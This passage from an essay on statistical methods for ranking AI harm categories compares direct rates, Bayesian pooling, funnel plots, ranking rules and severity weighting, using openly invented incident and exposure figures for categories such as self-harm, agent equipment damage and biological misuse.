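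In the RockCyber commentary, Lambros advises companies to spend first on risks that rank highly both among the experts and in the incident records, and to give their own exposure data more weight than any published ranking. For example, a company whose chatbots keep no memory between conversations has little reason to spend on preventing memory poisoning, even if the next edition ranks it first.

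## The three methods applied to the same seven AI harm categories

All the numbers in this table are invented, because the public databases record AI incidents but not exposure and so can't be used to try all three methods on one set of AI harms. A "relevant session" is one in which the harm could occur, such as a conversation about health (first row) or a run in which an AI agent controls machinery (sixth row).

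| Harm category | Incidents | Relevant sessions (millions) | Direct rate per million | Weight on own data | Pooled rate per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical advice | 18 | 12 | 1.5 | 86% | 1.46 |
| Privacy | 24 | 20 | 1.2 | 91% | 1.20 |
| Fraud | 9 | 10 | 0.9 | 83% | 0.96 |
| Discrimination | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 67% | 1.08 |
| Self-harm | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 33% | 1.83 |
| Agent damage to equipment | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 5% | 1.67 |
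| Biological misuse | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 20% | 1.00 |

The seven categories together have 59 incidents in 47.6 million sessions, a common rate of 1.24 per million. Equipment damage has the highest direct rate and biological misuse the lowest, but equipment damage has only one incident and biological misuse has none. The exact 95% interval is 0.25 to 56 per million for equipment damage and 0 to 7.4 per million for biological misuse.

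### What pooling does to one incident

The pooled rates use the gamma-Poisson model from the Scottish lip-cancer example. The prior has a shape of 2.5 and a rate of 2, so it has the same effect as adding 2.5 incidents and 2 million sessions to the data. Its mean is 1.25 incidents per million sessions, close to the common rate, and its standard deviation is 63% of the mean.

For equipment damage, the estimate is (1 + 2.5)/(0.1 + 2), or 1.67 per million, a sixth of the direct rate. Equipment damage now ranks below self-harm, which is at 1.83. Biological misuse rises from 0 to 1.00 and ranks just above fraud, which has nine incidents.

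The model also gives a probability that the true rate of equipment damage is above 5 per million. The incident raised this probability from 0.1% to 0.4%. Because it started so low, an analyst reading only the result would still conclude that a rate above 5 per million is almost impossible, even though the direct rate is 10 per million.

### A different target and a different shape

In small-area estimation, each category can have its own target. Suppose tests of agents in simulated factories, or accident records for older industrial robots, predict 6 incidents of equipment damage per million sessions. If that prediction is also given the weight of 2 million sessions, the prior adds 12 incidents instead of 2.5. The estimate becomes (1 + 12)/(0.1 + 2), or 6.2 per million, and the chance that the true rate is above 5 per million becomes 74%.

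The chance was already 70% before the incident, so the 74% comes almost entirely from the tests. The strength the analyst gives the prediction matters more than the incident does. If the shape stays at 2.5, as in the earlier formula for counts, the prediction counts for only 0.42 million sessions. The estimate is then 6.8 and the chance is 64%.

An analyst without such a prediction could use a mixture prior, which allows for a small group of categories with much higher rates. Suppose 95% of the prior's weight stays on the original distribution and 5% goes to a second one with a shape of 2.5 and a rate of 0.2, whose mean is 12.5 per million. Equipment damage had one incident in 0.1 million sessions, which is 2.9 times as probable in the high-rate group as in the ordinary one, so the chance that it belongs to the high-rate group rises from 5% to 13%. Its estimated rate becomes 3.0 per million,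 and the chance that its true rate is above 5 becomes 12%. No other category's estimate changes by more than 0.1.

So the same incident supports an estimate of 1.7, 3.0 or 6.2, depending on what the analyst believed beforehand.

### Roberto Clemente and the limits of safeguards

The standard example of pooling going wrong for an unusual case comes from baseball. Efron and Morris used the batting averages of 18 players after 45 attempts each to predict their averages for the rest of the 1970 season. Pooling cut the total squared error by more than two-thirds. But it lowered the prediction for Roberto Clemente, already known as an exceptional hitter, from 0.400 to 0.290, and he then hit 0.346. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, calls this the "Clemente problem" and describes Clemente as "learning too much from the experience of others".

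Limited translation, the cap on shrinkage used for the village incomes, improved the prediction for Clemente, and one version predicted 0.351. It made the prediction for Thurman Munson worse, because he was a good hitter who had started badly and his estimate needed the full shrinkage.

The cap makes no difference for equipment damage, because with a count of one it allows any estimate down to zero. It makes the estimate for biological misuse worse, because a count of zero has an estimated standard error of zero. The cap would force that estimate back to zero, as if half a million sessions had proved the harm impossible.

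Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, replace the normal prior with one that has longer tails. With a double exponential prior, shrinkage stops growing once a raw estimate is far enough from the mean. With a Cauchy prior, which has even longer tails, the prior matters less and less as the distance grows. Kenney, He and Gu (2016), in *Prior Distributions for Ranking Problems*, find that it is safer to make the tails too long than too short, because tails that are too long give a ranking about as good as one by raw estimates at worst, while tails that are too short can give a far worse one.

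Their result assumes that each estimate has a small error, and long tails help only when the data clearly conflict with the prior. Clemente's 18 hits in 45 attempts conflicted somewhat with the prior, but one incident in 100,000 sessions hardly does, because the original prior gives an 11% chance of at least one.

### What the funnel plot shows

A funnel plot compares each category with the common rate of 1.24, and every category is inside the 95% limits. At that rate, the expected number of equipment damage incidents is 0.12. The single incident observed is eight times that number, but a category with this little exposure would have at least one incident 12% of the time by chance.

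Two incidents would cross the upper 95% limit, and three would cross the upper 99.8% limit. If the true rate is 10 per million, a year with 0.1 million sessions produces three or more incidents only 8% of the time. At the 99.8% limit, the funnel plot would therefore miss a category with eight times the average rate in about 92% of such years.

More exposure would help the funnel plot sooner than it would help the pooled estimate. With a million sessions and a true rate of 10, the category would have an 87% chance of crossing the upper 99.8% limit. The typical result would be ten incidents, but the pooled estimate would still be only 4.2. When a category's observed rate is too high to attribute to chance and its pooled estimate is less than half that rate, there is good reason to stop pooling it with the others.

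### When every category has the same exposure

Analysts who work from an incident database usually have no separate exposure for each category, so in effect they give every category the same one. Pooling then can't change the order of the categories. With a shared exposure E, every category's estimate, (y + a)/(E + b), has the same denominator, so a category with more incidents always has a higher estimate.

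Other ranking rules don't change the order either. *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models* (Lin, Louis and colleagues, 2006) cites a 1998 result by Shen and Louis that ranking by direct estimates, by pooled estimates or by expected rank gives the same order when the units' posterior distributions are "stochastically ordered". This means that, of any two units, the same one is more likely to exceed a given rate, whatever that rate is. Gamma posteriors with a shared exposure always meet this condition.

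Suppose the analyst of the invented table knew only the total of 47.6 million sessions and gave each category a seventh of it, 6.8 million. The pooled rates would then follow the order of the counts: 3.0 for privacy, 2.3 for medical advice, 1.3 for fraud, 0.7 for discrimination, 0.6 for self-harm, 0.4 for equipment damage and 0.3 for biological misuse.

In a funnel plot, all seven points would be in one column, with the same expected number of incidents (8.4) and the same limits. Privacy, with 24 incidents, would be above the upper 99.8% limit, and medical advice, with 18, would be above the upper 95% limit. Self-harm, with three, would be close to the lower 95% limit. Equipment damage would be below that lower limit, so it would appear unusually safe even though it has the highest direct rate.

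This error is larger than any caused by the choice of prior. Even a rough estimate of exposure, correct to within a factor of three, would avoid it here. For equipment damage, the equal split is off by a factor of 68.

### Which ranking, and for what purpose

When the categories have different exposures, different rules can rank them in different orders, so the analyst has to choose a rule. Statisticians express this choice as a loss function, a formula for how bad each possible mistake is.

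If the loss is the squared distance between a category's estimated and true rank, it is best to order the categories by expected rank. A category's expected rank, counting from the top, is one plus the sum of every other category's chance of having a higher rate. If the loss is the number of categories placed on the wrong side of a cut-off, it is best to order them by their chance of being above it. To choose the few categories with the highest total, Kenney and colleagues recommend ordering by the posterior mean, which here is the pooled rate.

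The table applies all three rules to the original data and prior.

| Harm category | Pooled rate per million | Expected rank | Chance of a rate above 2 | Chance of a rate above 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 1.83 | 2.5 | 36% | 0.2% |
| Agent damage to equipment | 1.67 | 3.2 | 30% | 0.4% |
| Medical advice | 1.46 | 3.0 | 6% | practically 0% |
| Privacy | 1.20 | 4.1 | 0.2% | practically 0% |
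| Discrimination | 1.08 | 4.8 | 3% | practically 0% |
| Biological misuse | 1.00 | 5.1 | 8% | 0.01% |
| Fraud | 0.96 | 5.3 | 0.2% | practically 0% |

Equipment damage ranks second by pooled rate, third by expected rank and first by its chance of a rate above 5 per million. It ranks first on that chance because its rate is so uncertain. Self-harm is more likely than equipment damage to exceed 2 per million, about as likely to exceed 3, and less likely to exceed 5. Biological misuse also moves up, to third place, whether the limit is 2 or 5.

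The expected ranks run only from 2.5 to 5.3, although the possible ranks run from 1 to 7. Uncertain ranks shrink towards the middle, as uncertain rates do, and the narrow range fairly reflects how little we can learn about the order from these data.

Lin and colleagues recommend expected ranks when the whole order matters, as with schools that want to follow their own progress, and the chance of passing a cut-off when only one end of the order matters. People who rank AI harms mostly want to find the worst ones, so the chance of passing a cut-off suits them better. Using it also requires the analyst to state what rate would be too high, which a plain ranking does not.

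*Making the cut* (Henderson and Newton, 2016) addresses the bias seen in the American cancer maps, where raw rates favoured small counties and pooled rates favoured large ones. Its ranking rule maximises the expected overlap between the reported top group and the true top group, whatever the group's size. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues point out in *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models* (2006) that no single set of estimates is best for the individual values, the ranks and the spread. Shen and Louis proposed a compromise, which *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) sets out in three steps. The analyst estimates the overall distribution of true rates, ranks the units by expected rank, and then gives each unit the value at its position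 in the distribution. In the example, this would raise self-harm from 1.83 to 2.3 and lower equipment damage, in third place, from 1.67 to 1.4, so the compromise corrects the spread but doesn't protect the unusual category.

Even the best ranking rule can perform badly. Lin and colleagues ranked 3,173 American dialysis centres by their patients' death rates. Some of the centres they placed in the worst 10% had a chance as low as 45% of truly being in the worst 20%. Adding three more years of data raised that figure only to 57%. The dialysis centres had far more data than the seven AI harm categories have, and they were far more similar to one another.

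### Multiplying by severity

None of these rules depends on how bad an incident is. Suppose people could agree on how many points of severity to give each category, with an average privacy incident as one point. Expected harm is then the rate multiplied by the severity. The severities in the next table are invented too.

The last two columns instead use a limit on acceptable harm. If that limit is 100 points per million sessions, the highest acceptable rate for each category is 100 divided by its severity.

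| Harm category | Severity (points) | Expected harm per million sessions, direct rate | Expected harm per million sessions, pooled rate | Highest acceptable rate per million | Chance of exceeding it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical advice | 10 | 15 | 15 | 10 | practically 0% |
| Privacy | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 100 | practically 0% |
| Fraud | 3 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 33 | practically 0% |
| Discrimination | 3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 33 | practically 0% |
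| Self-harm | 100 | 300 | 183 | 1 | 87% |
| Agent damage to equipment | 20 | 200 | 33 | 5 | 0.4% |
| Biological misuse | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 99% |

Once severity is included, equipment damage ranks after self-harm and before medical advice under all four estimates. Its expected harm is 33 with the original prior, 60 with the mixture, 124 with the target of 6 and 200 with the direct rate. An analyst who only needs the order of these three categories therefore doesn't have to settle on a prior. The choice still matters for judging whether equipment damage is within the limit, because the chance that it exceeds the limit is 0.4%, 12% or 74%, depending on the prior.

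Pooling now affects biological misuse most. Although it has no incidents, it moves from last place to first, with more than five times the expected harm of self-harm. This result comes entirely from the prior, which assumes that biological misuse is about as common per session as fraud or bad medical advice. If experts instead put its rate at around 0.01 per million, its expected harm would be about 10 and it would drop to fourth.

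Correcting the first assumption would take a lot of data. The expected harm from biological misuse would fall below that of self-harm only after nearly 12 million sessions without an incident, instead of half a million. When severity is large, shrinkage can make a safe category look dangerous just as easily as it can hide a dangerous one, which is the usual criticism of it.

Multiplying by exposure as well gives the total expected harm and changes the order again. Equipment damage drops from third place to last, with about 3 points, because there are so few sessions. Medical advice, at 176, is now close behind self-harm, at 183. The total is the better guide for dividing up this year's safety budget, but harm per million sessions is more useful for deciding whether to allow a tenfold increase in agents that control machinery.

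The severity has to be an average over all incidents, including very rare catastrophes. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 cases of biological misuse are harmless attempts worth one point each, and the other is a catastrophe worth a million. The average is about 1,000 points, but anyone who looked at a few typical cases would estimate 1.

Ordinal ratings, such as the MIT tracker's severity levels, don't work in this calculation. Suppose privacy is rated 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, fraud and discrimination 2, medical advice and equipment damage 3, self-harm 4 and biological misuse 5. Multiplying the pooled rates by these ratings would put self-harm first, with biological misuse and equipment damage tied for second. It would count a biological incident as only five times as bad as a privacy leak.

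Indices that avoid this multiplication don't give a stable order either. The unevenness index from Giudici and colleagues ranks environmental harm first and malicious content last. Their other index, which measures how far ratings lean towards the severe end, ranks malicious content first and environmental harm last for direct harm.

### Hospitals do the same job, harm categories don't

Spiegelhalter and colleagues thought their methods for hospitals would be useful wherever people need to summarise data on "multiple comparable units". Hospitals treating heart attacks are comparable because the illness is much the same in each, the treatments come from the same textbooks, and death within 30 days means the same thing everywhere. Even so, a single target was wrong for small hospitals.

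Fertility clinics, Scottish districts and American villages are comparable in the same way. The table of drugs and side effects is less uniform, but it had hundreds of thousands of cells for estimating how ratios vary. The OWASP security risks are the most similar to AI harm categories, and Lambros and Wilson didn't pool the rates of those risks.

AI harm categories don't share a unit of exposure. One session of an agent running a machine might last for hours and include 50 commands. Counted in commands, equipment damage has one incident in 5 million, a direct rate of 0.2 per million. If the analyst applies the same prior to commands, the estimate is (1 + 2.5)/(5 + 2), or 0.5 per million commands. That equals 25 per million sessions, compared with 1.67 when the analyst counted sessions. Changing only the unit makes pooling raise the estimate instead of lowering it, and would make a funnel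 plot mark the category as unusually safe. Patients can't be redefined in this way, which is one reason pooling hospitals is easier to defend.

Analysts therefore have to justify exchangeability for each set of categories. Cancer researchers have to do the same in basket trials, which test a single drug on small groups of patients, each with a different cancer. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* gives the usual argument, that all the patients share a genetic change and so may respond similarly to the drug.

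Some AI harms are linked in a similar way. Bad medical advice and encouragement of self-harm can both come from a chatbot that agrees too readily with its user, and one faulty update could make both more common. Fraud and biological misuse both depend on people with bad intentions, but there are far more would-be fraudsters than would-be bioterrorists. Equipment damage has the weakest link to the others because it depends on sensors, machines and physical safeguards that play no part in a conversation.

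*How to add baskets to an ongoing basket trial with information borrowing* describes a model that partially links groups of patients. It gives each group a set probability of being exchangeable with the others and, with the remaining probability, analyses the group alone under its own prior. An analyst of AI harms could give medical advice a 95% probability of being exchangeable with the other categories and equipment damage 50%, but would have to defend both numbers in public.

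The categories could also be split into groups before pooling, but the result can depend on the split. Efron describes brain scans of six dyslexic children and six others, compared at 15,443 points. A joint analysis found significant differences at 198 points. Separate analyses of the front and back halves of the brain found 281 in the front and none in the back. Efron leaves open which analysis is correct. Each half had thousands of points, but equipment damage would be in a group of its own, with no other category to pool it with.

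### When shrinkage hides a distinct category

Shrinkage can hide a category that truly differs from the rest. This can happen for several reasons, and each needs its own check. Ohlssen, Sharples and Spiegelhalter (2007), in *A hierarchical modelling framework for identifying unusual performance in health care providers*, distinguish "extreme" from "divergent" performance. An extreme category is at the far end of the distribution that all the categories share, while a divergent one doesn't belong to that distribution, although pooling treats it as if it did.

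The simplest check for too little exposure is to print the weight on each category's own data beside its estimate. For equipment damage that weight is 5%, so readers can see that the estimate of 1.67 comes mostly from data on other harms. The analyst can also calculate how much exposure would be enough. If the true rate is 10, the pooled estimate will typically reach 5 only after 1.5 million sessions, 15 times as many as in the table.

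**Checking whether the target fits.** The check used for the small American hospitals, adding up the predictions for a group of similar units, doesn't work well here. The model predicts a total of 2.5 incidents next year for the three categories with the least exposure, and a true rate of 10 for equipment damage would raise that total only to 3.3. Unless the analyst can find more machines of the same kind, perhaps in other companies' records, the best check is to repeat the calculation with a target from outside the table and publish both results.

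If the prior assumes too little variation between categories, the seven counts can't correct it. The four largest categories have 46 of the 47.6 million sessions, and their rates are close enough for chance to explain the differences. The values of a and b that make the seven counts most probable therefore imply no true variation, and every category would get an estimate of 1.24. Marshall's moment method gives a prior worth about 12 million sessions and an estimate of 1.3 for equipment damage. The standard deviation of 63% used above was a fairly generous judgement.

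The analyst can vary the prior and see when the order changes. If the prior's mean stays at 1.25, equipment damage moves ahead of self-harm once the standard deviation exceeds the mean. At 141% of the mean, for example, the estimates are 3.0 for equipment damage and 2.5 for self-harm. Anyone who thinks that kinds of AI harm differ in frequency by factors of ten or more should expect a standard deviation at least that large, and so should rank equipment damage first.

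**No room for a high-rate group.** In *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials*, Best, Price and colleagues (2021) check a mixture prior with a tipping-point analysis, which finds the prior weight at which the conclusion changes. The table shows this analysis for equipment damage.

| Prior weight on the high-rate group | Weight after one incident | Estimated rate per million | Chance of a rate above 5 |
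| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 1.7 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 3% | 1.9 | 3% |
| 5% | 13% | 3.0 | 12% |
| 20% | 42% | 5.8 | 37% |
| 50% | 74% | 9.1 | 66% |

A prior weight of just 0.6%, applied to every category, is enough to rank equipment damage above self-harm, so the order of these two categories is too fragile to rely on. A rate above 5 becomes more likely than not only when the prior weight reaches about 31%. That conclusion is more robust, and people can argue about whether 31% is reasonable.

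Marshall and Spiegelhalter, in a later paper on checking hierarchical models, test whether a unit belongs with the others by looking for conflict between its own data and what the rest of the model predicts for it. For equipment damage, the prior gives an 11% chance of at least one incident, so the one incident observed so far is not in conflict with it. The prior gives less than a 1% chance of two or more, so the analyst can state in advance that a second incident at the same exposure will end the pooling of this category. This rule is slow, because a true rate of 10 would produce two or more incidents in only 26% of years.

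As with Stein's result, pooling reduces only the total error, which counts mistakes in severe and mild categories alike. Analysts can check whether this matters by weighting each error by severity before comparing the methods, and by separately estimating how much harm an error in each severe category could cause. If the true rate of equipment damage is 10 per million sessions and a company plans for 1.67, it will underestimate the harm by 167 points per million sessions. At the current 0.1 million sessions a year, that is about 17 points a year, less than the harm from privacy leaks. At 10 million, it would be 1,667 points a year, more than all the other expected harm in the table combined. Analysts need to investigate the rate before the number of sessions grows. A few thousand supervised test runs with real machines would not be enough, because even at a rate of 10 per million they would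 probably produce no incident. Analysts would need records of near misses, which are more common than damage and would give them a count larger than one.
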